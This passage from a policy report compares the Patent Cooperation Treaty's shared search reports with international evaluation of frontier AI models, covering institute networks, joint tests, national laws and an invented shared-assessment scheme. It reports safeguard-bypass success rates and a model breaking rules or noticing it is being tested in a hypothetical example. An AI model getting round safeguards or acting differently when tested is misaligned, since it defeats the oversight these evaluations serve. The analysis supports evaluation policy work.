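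Japan, Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States tried again in 2021, hoping that such changes of position would let their proposal pass. WIPO's *Formal Integration of the Patent Prosecution Highway into the PCT* (2021) sets out the proposal, which gave members a choice between opting out by notice and opting in by notice. Support was broad this time, but one delegation, unnamed in the summary, remained opposed. It argued that applicants would favour authorities that find little, since a report listing only A documents qualifies an application for faster examination. It also thought that a highway inside the treaty would be used to put pressure on developing countries in trade negotiations. The working group again asked for a revised version.

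The point about lenient authorities is a good one, and it does not depend on concerns about sovereignty. Under the ordinary system, a weak search gets an applicant little more than a favourable opinion. If a favourable opinion also brings faster examination, applicants have a reason to avoid thorough searchers. The existing agreements already create this incentive. The proposal would have extended it to every participating country, unless the rules also let offices choose whose opinions they accepted, as the European office had wanted in 2014.

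### Has the treaty failed at sharing work?

John Thomas of Georgetown University's law school argues in *Reprioritizing International Patent Law* (2026) that the PCT has not achieved its goals of cutting examiners' workloads and getting offices to share work, and that it now makes these inefficiencies worse. He argues that inventors like the system mainly because it lets them put off filing elsewhere. He also objects that PCT fees largely finance WIPO instead of paying for examination.

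Thomas proposes an additional route, which the patent offices would run themselves. An applicant would file once with one office, and other countries would treat the application as a direct national filing. The PCT already gives an international application the effect of a national one in every member state, but a long international phase follows, which Thomas's route would presumably avoid. The route would also save applicants money and paperwork. But a single filing does not by itself provide a small office with search results, so the benefit to small offices would depend largely on what the offices sent one another afterwards.

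The search reports seem to save large offices some work, and the smallest offices rely on them heavily, so it is too strong to say they failed. It is much fairer to say that the attempts to go beyond the reports failed. The joint searches ended when the free trial did, and after years of growth the Patent Prosecution Highway is still used for only a small share of applications. In 2013 applicants made a little over 6,300 highway requests on the basis of PCT opinions, out of nearly 540,000 entries into the national phase.

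WIPO takes the contrary view that the system has untapped potential and that better reports would bring it out. It still describes the reports as a "flying start" for national examiners, the phrase its secretariat used in 1970. In WIPO's *PCT User Survey 2025*, 1,085 people with experience of the national phase gave the international phase a combined score of 85 for the value it adds to national processing. However, they were applicants and their representatives, who may value the extra time as much as the search. WIPO also has a financial interest in the system, since PCT fees brought in about three-quarters of its revenue in 2013.

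The American government has moved closer to WIPO's position. In 2009 it wanted a new PCT, but at WIPO's 2026 assemblies it called the treaty "highly successful" and asked members to strengthen it without reopening it (USPTO, 2026).

The American office is also trying another way to get more out of the reports. Since April 2026 it has been selecting some unexamined applications from the international route. Each applicant must review the international search report and opinion, then choose whether to go ahead, wait 12 months or abandon the application. Applicants who don't reply lose their applications. The USPTO's *PCT Informed Examination Request Pilot Program* (2026) says the purpose is to reduce the backlog. Okada's evidence that Japanese applicants dropped more applications after better searches suggests that the idea could work. The trial, which runs until April 2027, does not require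 examiners to trust a foreign colleague's work.

### Searching with AI

Automated searching may change how useful a shared search is. In October 2025 the US patent office began a pilot in which an AI system searches the prior art before an examiner opens the application, and sends the applicant up to ten documents in order of relevance. Borella (2026) reported that the office extended the pilot in April 2026 and waived its fee. The law firm Foley & Lardner noted at the launch that applications arriving through the PCT's national phase were not eligible, so the pilot covers applications that arrive without an international report.

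The heads of the five largest offices agreed in June 2026 to cooperate more closely on AI and to review their 2021 plan for it. According to heise's *Protection Rights Alliance*, algorithms are to help with research and preparation while humans make the final decisions. The heads also want to modernise the highway so that offices can exchange data automatically.

Thomas argues that the idea of a shared report rests on assumptions about individual offices' capacity that AI has made outdated. If a machine can search for a few dollars, a large office has less reason to wait for someone else's search, or to trust it. Wada found that examiners missed documents from distant countries, and that gap might also shrink because software can read Japanese and German patents equally well. Small offices could run their own searches for the first time, or they could come to depend on a tool that a larger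 office or a private firm supplies.

If many offices used the same tool, a second search would also be a weaker check on the first, since both would tend to miss the same documents. A cheaper search would not have settled the disagreement between countries A and B over the migraine patch, because their examiners already had the same documents.

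## Who evaluates frontier AI models across borders now, and who decides?

The governments that test frontier models have a young network of institutes, a few joint exercises and voluntary agreements with some developers. No treaty requires any of them to test a model or share the results with other countries. Patent offices, by contrast, already had a treaty, appointed authorities and more than 30 years of shared reports when they first tried searching together.

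### The network of AI institutes

The network began in November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only developing country in it, and China and India are not members. Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) reports that the members met in Seoul this year, alongside a large machine learning conference, to discuss the science of evaluation.

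The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new focus reflects the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had already dropped the word "safety" from their names.

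The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. It hosted the San Diego meeting, where members reached a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations. NIST (2026) says that the consensus reflects many of CAISI's own efforts, including its draft guidance, and that CAISI will keep advocating for American interests in the network. One of the institutes best placed to write shared reports therefore openly treats the common method as a matter of national advantage, though governments say similar things in most standards bodies.

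The network works on methods for testing models. It does not examine each new model for its members, and nobody appoints an institute to do so, whereas the PCT's members appoint searching authorities.

### What the joint exercises found

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's first joint exercise, which took place in time for its launch. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, on academic knowledge, ability to work in several languages, and whether it invented facts when it should have relied on a supplied text. The network reported that seemingly small differences in method could change the results. The techniques that hosting companies use to make a model run faster could too, so two institutes that test a model through different companies may not be testing exactly the same system.

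The second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and put them to two downloadable models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the safeguards.

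The models' safeguards held up better in some languages than in others. Testers often use a second language model to judge thousands of answers, because human reviewers are slow and expensive. In this exercise, how well the automated judge agreed with the human reviewers also varied by language. An institute that works only in English would have missed both problems, much as a searching authority misses documents it can't read.

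The third exercise, published in July 2025, moved on to agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Australia's Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The participants took tasks from public benchmarks and concentrated on problems of method rather than ranking the models.

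The published participant lists for the second and third exercises name nine of the ten members, omitting only the United States. (The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* gives the list for the third.) But the Singaporean institute counts nine partners besides itself in the third exercise, so the lists may be incomplete.

In the third exercise, agents struggled to handle sensitive data properly even when nobody was attacking them. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes followed up on their own with more realistic tasks, designed to show when an agent leaks data during routine work. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) warns that people and automated judges may mark such cases differently because they disagree about the task and its context. For example, an agent asked to brief a colleague might include a customer's medical history in the email. One reviewer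 may call this a leak while another thinks the colleague needed to know, and better software would not settle that disagreement.

These exercises were useful for learning how to test. But the models in the first two were already public, and no government was waiting to decide anything about them.

### One unreleased model and two sets of results

The British and American institutes have come closer to a shared report. In late 2024 they tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published a joint report on each. Each institute ran largely its own tests, so the work was joint mainly in its timing and publication.

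The American and British tests of o1's hacking ability pointed in opposite directions. The American institute used 40 public challenges, of which o1 solved 45% and the best older model solved 35%. The British institute used 47 challenges, some private. Among those it rated as suitable for a cybersecurity apprentice, o1 solved 36% and the best older model solved 46%. A minister who read only the American half of the report would have thought o1 a clear advance in hacking, although the British results suggested a step back.

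Neither institute necessarily made a mistake. They used different challenges and different software to let the model use a computer. Such scores also depend on how many attempts testers allow. Both institutes cautioned that their time and resources were limited. The models are long out of date, but the same difficulty could arise with any model because it came from the testing.

Patent examiners disagree too, but they can check an X document by reading it. A government can't check a score without access to the model, the test questions and the testers' software, and institutes keep some questions private so that developers can't train on them.

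### What access developers give, and on what terms

Testers can study a downloadable model without asking anyone. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them much easier to misuse than American ones. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The American Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that American AI dominates. The tests may well have been sound, but a government such as Indonesia's or Brazil's would have reason to want a second evaluation from someone else.

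The strongest American models cannot be downloaded, so testers depend on the developers for access. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Britain's institute has similar voluntary arrangements. None of these agreements gives a third country a right to the test results.

Developers can give the institutes generous access. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had given both institutes early versions of its safeguards, models in configurations ranging from fully protected to unprotected, internal documents, and data on how its safeguards responded during the tests. OpenAI let both institutes test ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two unknown security flaws that could have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent could reach, and OpenAI said it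 fixed them within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

This kind of testing suits the developer because it improves the product before customers see it. It fits less well with a public report, since attackers could use a full description of an unfixed weakness. The public mostly learns what the institute and the company are willing to publish, which is sometimes a lot. For example, the campaign group PauseAI cites the British institute's finding that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

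At a parliamentary hearing on 30 November 2026, the British MP Liam Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives a transcript, but it does not include Anthropic's reasons, and the evaluator may have been a private body. Under the PCT, by contrast, an applicant who dislikes a search report can withdraw the application before publication but cannot edit the report.

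In June 2026, the American government added another channel through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order told security agencies to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The access comes with conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.

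A draft from May had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order has no provision for sharing them with other governments. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the administration finished the voluntary framework in August but had not released it by 10 September.

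The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision. It accepts that this would add time and expense. The proposal separates assessment from decision within one country, roughly as the PCT does between countries.

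### What governments can decide

No government examines every frontier model for dangerous abilities and then allows or forbids it, the way a national patent office grants or refuses every application. China's procedure comes closest, and the United States has stopped two models by other means. Most other legal powers concern what a developer must do and disclose, or what a regulator may do once a model is on sale.

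Three of the laws place duties directly on developers. These laws determine which models they cover mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| Law | What it covers | Main duties | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, stricter tier for general-purpose models | Models presumed to pose "systemic risk", from 10^25 operations | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
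| California, SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties fall on firms with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act, as the governor agreed it in December 2025 | Large developers of frontier models | Publish safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

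**The European Union.** A developer does not need the EU's permission to release a general-purpose model, but it must notify the Commission within two weeks if the model reaches the threshold for systemic risk. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also committed to sending the AI Office a report on such a model's risks and safeguards by the time it goes on the market. The developer writes this report itself, and the public doesn't see the full version.

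If the Commission is worried about a model, the Act lets it demand documents. If these are not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access that can extend to source code. Under Article 93, it can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Commission to enforce these duties with fines. A withdrawal would apply in all 27 member states, so the EU would act as a single decider. But the Commission would be taking a model off the market for a stated reason, whereas a patent office must decide every application whose owner pursues it.

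Neither California nor New York has given itself the power to approve a model. California's law, in force since January 2026, instead requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment with each new frontier model and say how far outside evaluators took part. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours. California can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own, which is a small form of mutual recognition. New York's similar act is due to take effect in January 2027. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws, so these powers may not last in their present form.

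**China.** Since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion. The law calls the second step a filing, but in practice the internet regulator and its local offices test the model, and the service launches only once it is on the register.

A 2024 technical document set pass marks for China's assessment. It told companies to prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. This assessment is the closest equivalent to examining a patent, because it has an applicant, a test, a standard and a yes or no before launch. But the listed risks are mostly about content, such as threats to state power, discrimination and breaches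 of privacy, and the assessment was not designed to test whether a model can break into a power station. The rules also leave out models that a company builds or uses without offering them to the public in China.

The United Kingdom has one of the most experienced AI evaluation institutes but no law that lets it stop a frontier model. The institute has said since 2024 that it is not a regulator and does not declare any model safe. This resembles the PCT's rule that a searching authority may not say whether an invention is patentable, but in Britain no other body then makes the decision.

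Countries can block AI services under general laws even if they have no AI laws. Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there for about four weeks in 2023, and in January 2025 it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. Both orders concerned privacy rather than danger. Because the services stayed available in other countries, the orders resemble national patent decisions more than anything in the frontier laws does.

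### The American decision of June 2026

Executive Order 14409 states that its framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines, but the order's text rules this out.

On 12 June, ten days after the President signed the order, the Department of Commerce used a different power, export controls, to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's newest models. The government cited national security, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (Irish Times, 2026) reports that the company responded by suspending both models for all users, Americans included.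 Every customer's nationality would have been very hard to check overnight. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

In July, the Trump administration was dictating which companies could have the most advanced models, according to two people familiar with the matter quoted in a CNBC story that ChinaTechNews reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). It had also asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not give approvals for private companies' releases. These accounts may both be accurate, because a government that has just frozen one company's models hardly needs a formal approval procedure for companies to take its requests seriously.

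The June order was more drastic than the refusal of a patent, which affects only one territory and comes with reasons under a published law. The order took two models away from hospitals in Lyon and banks in Nairobi as well, and the French and Kenyan governments had no part in the decision. If the PCT worked this way, a refusal in the inventor's home country would end the application everywhere.

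### The Manchester Compact

Britain has made the most recent attempt to organise evaluation internationally. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He was responding partly to a letter from the AI Security Institute, which warned, with high uncertainty, that on the present course "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

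*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts must be able to check that developers are managing the risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and be kept from bad actors.

Only the third guardrail bears on shared evaluation, and so far it is a single sentence. Burnham told the committee that the experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs". That would let them see much more than they could in a few weeks of access before a release, though experts who work inside a company for years may find it harder to stay independent of it. The announcement leaves open who would choose or pay them, whether they would come from one country or several, which governments would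 read their reports, and what should happen when they find that a company is managing a risk badly.

Two further offers in the announcement are more concrete. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, where the United States hands the presidency to Britain. Burnham also said that Britain was opening the institute's expertise to other countries to help make frontier models safe. A country without its own testers could obtain technical findings from London, as a small patent office obtains them from a searching authority, though Britain has not said what it would share or whether developers would consent. The latest budget should fund some of this work, since it put another £500 million towards a package that includes frontier AI testing, cyber defence, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

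No other government has signed the Compact. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that it is not an agreed pact and that Burnham is asking other governments for support. The obstacles, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, include American reservations, China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. Unlike the network of institutes, the G20 includes both the United States and China.

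Britain will put international agreement ahead of dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although members of Parliament want stronger oversight at home. If the Compact were agreed tomorrow and independent experts reported that a developer was handling a serious risk badly, the British government would have no specific power to keep the model off the market.

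## How would a PCT-style assessment of an AI model work?

No published proposal seems to model the evaluation of AI on the PCT. Scholars have suggested many other kinds of international body for AI, which the review *International AI Institutions* sorts into seven institutional models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) borrows from two nuclear arrangements, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The design below was therefore invented for this report to test the comparison. It copies each part of the PCT except where a direct copy would clearly fail.

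Nine governments and nine companies came fairly close to PCT-style assessment on 9 November 2026, when they signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The signatories, who include Britain, France, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, while each country's own authorities would set or recognise the safety standards. But they did not appoint anyone to test a model on the others' behalf, and neither the United States nor China signed.

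### Filing a model

A patent application is a fixed text, so everyone who reads the search report knows what the examiner searched. A developer would likewise have to file one fixed version of the model, with the instructions, tools and safeguards planned for its release. Testers would also need a copy with weaker safeguards, to see what the model could do for someone who got past them. In May 2026 the American institute, CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, and developers may already supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

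The developer would file with the AI institute in its home country. The institute would check that the filing was complete and pass it on, as a receiving office does under the PCT. If the developer later changed the model, it would file the new version for a shorter retest. Any member could file a model that the public can download, since testers need no permission to study it. The PCT has no similar rule.

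Filing at home lets the home government block the process. Article 27(8) of the PCT, in WIPO's text, allows a state to limit its residents' right to file abroad to protect its general economic interests, as well as its national security. The Trump administration did something similar without a treaty. It asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's institute before release, and had dropped the request by October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. A treaty with the PCT's clause would have permitted the original request, so Britain's access would be no more secure than it is now.

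### Choosing the evaluating authorities

Some of the member states' institutes would act as evaluating authorities, the counterparts of the PCT's searching authorities. An assembly of the member states would appoint them for fixed terms after hearing from a technical committee. Each would sign an agreement to follow the common rules and run a quality system. The PCT's new model agreement, which takes effect in 2028, also allows either side to leave with a year's notice (WIPO, *Extension of Appointment of the International Searching and Preliminary Examining Authorities*, 2026).

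The members would need to decide what qualifies an institute. The PCT's minimum of 100 technically qualified staff suits large patent offices, but head count would be a poor guide to whether an institute can test a frontier model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) covers more useful questions about each institute's part in the network's three joint exercises, including whether it helped design the tests, whether and how it ran the models, and whether the tests suited its language. The AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators on independence, depth of access and transparency. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* mentions this standard but warns that there are still few qualified evaluators.

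The ten members of the existing network are the obvious candidates to test AI models, but the list could stay open. At the 1970 conference, when some delegations wanted a single searching authority, Brazil proposed that any member whose office met the minimum requirements could host one, according to WIPO. The same rule would let India or Brazil apply to test AI models. An institute could also decline work it was not equipped to do, as searching authorities can. For example, an institute without secure facilities for biology might leave the biology tests to another institute.

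Under WIPO's regulations, a searching authority must also hold an appointment for preliminary examination, so that it can assess amended claims. Similarly, an evaluating authority would have to retest a model after the developer fixed it. Otherwise a developer that fixed a problem identified in the report would have no way to show governments that the fix worked.

A patent applicant can choose when several searching authorities are available. An AI developer with the same freedom might pick the most lenient testers, so it would choose only the lead authority. The treaty's secretariat would assign two other institutes to comment on the draft and run their own tests, much as examiners did in the joint search pilots. Britain and Canada took a small step in this direction in October 2026 with an agreement, set out in the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026),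 that commits them to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges.

### A minimum set of tests

Under the PCT, every searching authority must consult the same minimum documentation. Similarly, every authority evaluating an AI model would have to run the same minimum set of tests, and could add others. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, provides part of the groundwork by giving advice on choosing, running and debugging tests that a computer can mark.

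One piece of that advice would suit a treaty well. Testers should mark every model's answers in the same way, but they need not give every model the same prompts, because a prompt that happens not to suit a model shows very little about what it can do. The minimum set could therefore fix the tasks and the marking and leave the prompting to each authority, which would record what it tried.

The guidance does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also leaves out studies of whether people do a task better with the model's help, and the interpretation of results. A government worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons would most want to know about these things, so the members would have to agree on much of the minimum set from scratch. The network plans to focus particularly on agents in its next round of guidance,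 according to Britain's AI Security Institute in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The tests would also need more secrecy than patent documents. An examiner loses nothing if applicants have read the whole minimum documentation, but a developer could make the scores meaningless by training a model on published test questions. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian industry ministry (ISED), Canada's AI Safety Institute recommends holding back part of every test set, and says that only withholding a large part would reduce the problem much. The authorities would need a shared private stock of tests, and would have to replace any test on which the leading models all scored near the top.

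### What goes into the report

WIPO's guidelines bar examiners from including opinions, reasoning or arguments in the search report. Those belong in the written opinion. An evaluating authority could likewise record what the testers did and what happened in one document, and explain what the testers think the results mean in another. Another institute could then use the results without accepting the explanation.

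Neither document would state whether the model was safe enough to sell in any country. An AI treaty could copy the PCT's ban on statements about national law almost word for word.

The Canadian institute's advice covers most of what the record of results should contain: the purpose of each test, the method, the model's exact version and settings, the limits of the results and any conflict of interest. The institute also recommends a confidence interval for almost every score. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its score on a different set of similar questions would probably fall between 74% and 89%, so a rival that scored 87% on the first set may not be any better.

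The report's format would take some negotiation. According to the AI Security Institute, members of the network could not agree in San Diego on how flexible a report template should be. The French institute advises testers to start from the decision their work will inform and ask which results would change it. A shared report has to serve many decisions, so the authority should give the scores themselves and not only whether they pass an agreed threshold.

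The authority would include doubtful results in its report, just as a PCT search report includes documents of uncertain date. If a model appeared to recognise some tasks as tests, the authority would report the results with and without those tasks and let each government choose which to use.

### Who sees the report

Under Article 30 of the PCT, an application stays confidential until publication, when it becomes open to everyone. An AI treaty would instead have to give governments the findings before the model's release and keep some findings permanently secret because they would help attackers.

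The Canadian institute distinguishes three audiences, which would translate into three versions of the report:

- The public would get the main scores, their uncertainty and a general description of the tests.
- Member governments would also get the detailed results, including those on dangerous abilities, under rules on secrecy.
- The developer would get the full account of any weaknesses, so that it could fix them.

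Article 38 of the PCT is a partial precedent for tiered access. Without the applicant's permission, only the national offices that the applicant has chosen for the purpose may see the file of a preliminary examination, and only once the report exists (WIPO). The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which draws on discussions among the forum's member AI companies, similarly separates what the public may see from what only trusted experts may see and what should stay private.

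Members would still argue about the middle version. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), Lara Thurnherr of King's College London proposes that the British and American institutes share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide on the rest case by case. Under a treaty with many members, deciding case by case could mean that a distant government learned much less than a close ally, so the treaty would need to fix a minimum that every member received.

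### The national stage

Each government would then apply its own law. It could allow the model, restrict it, ask for changes or only warn its hospitals and banks. As under the PCT, the shared findings would not be binding.

A government could also run top-up tests, the counterpart of a national office's top-up search. The most useful would cover its own languages and systems. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that people use AI through applications built on models, so testing the model alone is not enough. A foreign authority is unlikely to test how a model behaves inside another country's tax software. Article 27(6) of the PCT allows national law to require an applicant to supply evidence on any condition of patentability, and a similar clause would let a government make the developer pay for some of this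 testing.

Governments could not simply add a shared technical report to their existing procedures. Tech Policy Press notes that evaluation methods are changing faster than the formal standards that would make results comparable and reusable across jurisdictions. Until those standards exist, a member might accept the report as evidence and still ask the developer for a separate one that meets its own legal requirements.

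### One model, four decisions

An example shows how the parts fit together. Every number in it is invented, and so are the countries. A developer files a new model, and the lead authority runs three tests from the minimum set:

| Test | What the testers did | Result | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Had the model try to break into 50 simulated company networks | Succeeded in 31, or 62% | 48–74% |
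| Biology | Made 300 attempts to get past the safeguards and obtain forbidden help with dangerous organisms | Succeeded in 12, or 4% | 2–7% |
| Behaviour | Set 400 tasks that were easier to finish by breaking a rule | Model broke the rule in 24, or 6% | 4–9% |

The ranges account only for chance in which tasks the testers used, so the written opinion would have to discuss separately whether the testers failed to get the model's best performance and whether the automatic grader was faulty.

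Four countries receive the same report. Each has decided in advance how high a score it will accept on each test:

| Country | Cyber limit | Biology limit | Behaviour limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 50% | 10% | 10% | Only approved security teams may use the model for now |
| L | 80% | 5% | 10% | No release until the developer strengthens the biology safeguards |
| M | 80% | 5% | 5%, for government use only | Public release, but officials must approve each action the model takes for a government department |
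| N | 80% | 10% | 10% | Release, except that the model must refuse laboratory questions in the national language |

Country K has many hospitals with old computers, so it set a low limit for cyber. The developer might object that the bottom of the range, 48%, is within the limit. K can reply that its law uses the best estimate, or it can ask for more tests. Halving the width of the range would take about four times as many simulated networks, or 200 instead of 50.

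L and M both set a 5% limit for biology but reach different results. M compares the limit with the best estimate, 4%, and is satisfied. L compares it with the top of the range, 7%, because it thinks a mistake about biological weapons would be too serious to risk. Further testing could not show which of them is right about how cautious to be. M's concern is behaviour, where the best estimate of 6% exceeds its limit for government departments.

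Based on the shared report alone, N would have allowed the model without conditions. But N's institute makes 200 attempts to get past the biology safeguards in the national language, and 36 succeed. This 18% success rate (uncertainty range 13–24%) is well over N's limit. N reports the finding to the lead authority and the other members, which may also have speakers of that language.

The report also contains a doubtful result. In 40 of the 400 behaviour tasks, the model wrote in its reasoning that it might be taking part in a test, and it kept the rule every time. Excluding those tasks raises the rate of rule-breaking from 6% to 6.7% and the top of the range from 8.8% to 9.7%, which changes none of the four decisions. But if L had set its behaviour limit at 9% instead of 10%, it would have had to decide whether to count the 40 tasks.

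### How many countries make sharing worthwhile?

The cost calculation is simple. Let one country's full assessment cost one unit, so that n countries working separately spend n units. With sharing, they pay for one joint report, which costs s units, and each country then redoes a fraction t of the work. The total is s + tn. Sharing saves effort when this is less than n, which is the same as saying that

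n > s / (1 − t)

Patent data can supply rough values for t and s. When the economists compared foreign reports with an office's own, the largest fall they found in technology classes searched was 37%. If a good report spares each country that share of the work, t is 0.63. The natural starting value for s is 1, meaning that the joint report takes as much work as one national assessment. The alternative is 1.5, because the European Patent Office estimated that a joint search by three offices took about 150% of the usual time. Sharing then saves work with three or more countries if s is 1 (1 / 0.37 is about 2.7) and with five or more if s is 1.5 (1.5 / 0.37 is about 4.05).

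| Countries | Working separately | Sharing, s = 1 | Sharing, s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.26 | 2.76 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 2.89 | 3.39 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 3.52 | 4.02 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.65 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 7.30 | 7.80 |

The savings are small near the break-even point. Three countries would save about 4% and ten would save 22–27%. No matter how many countries join, the savings can't exceed 37%, because each country would still do 63% of the work.

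These values are rough proxies for cost, and they favour sharing. The number of classes an examiner searches is not the same as hours worked, and nobody has measured either for AI tests. The economists' average saving was 20–30%, which puts t between 0.7 and 0.8. Sharing would then need four to six countries to reduce total cost if s is 1, and six to eight if s is 1.5. The European office searched about as many classes after a foreign report as after its own, which would make t equal to 1 and the joint report an extra expense, no matter how many countries receive it.

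The formula makes sharing look less favorable by assuming that every country redoes part of the work, even the one whose institute wrote the report. If that country accepted its own institute's findings, the total would fall to s + t(n − 1). With t at 0.63, sharing would then take less work than separate assessments with only two countries if s is 1, or three if s is 1.5. However, patent offices do not always trust their own international searches that much.

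The calculation also leaves out the developer, who would arrange secure access for one main round of tests instead of many. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* argues that standardised evaluations could make it cheaper for companies to operate across borders. The number n includes only countries that would otherwise have tested the model themselves. A country without testers would save nothing by joining, but it would receive findings it could not get any other way.

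## Which conditions behind the PCT hold for frontier AI, and which do not?

The cost calculation assumes that a government could use a foreign report on an AI model much as a patent office uses a foreign search report. Patent offices can share reports partly because of what they examine. Few of the conditions they rely on appear in the treaty, because in 1970 nobody needed to write them down. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows which of these conditions also hold for frontier models.

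### A decision affects only the country that makes it

In the migraine patch case, country B granted a patent on the device and country A refused one, so anyone could make the patch in A but only the company could make it in B. Neither country had to live with the other's choice. Some effects cross borders, since a factory in A could export cheap copies to a third country with no patent, but B's patent would still keep them out of B.

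The countries that assessed the invented AI model are in a different position. Country K limited the model to approved security teams because its hospitals have old computers. Country N released it to the public and restricted only laboratory questions. A criminal in N could use the model to break into a hospital in K, and K's decision would not prevent it. Against such attacks, K's safety depends more on the most permissive country's rules than on its own.

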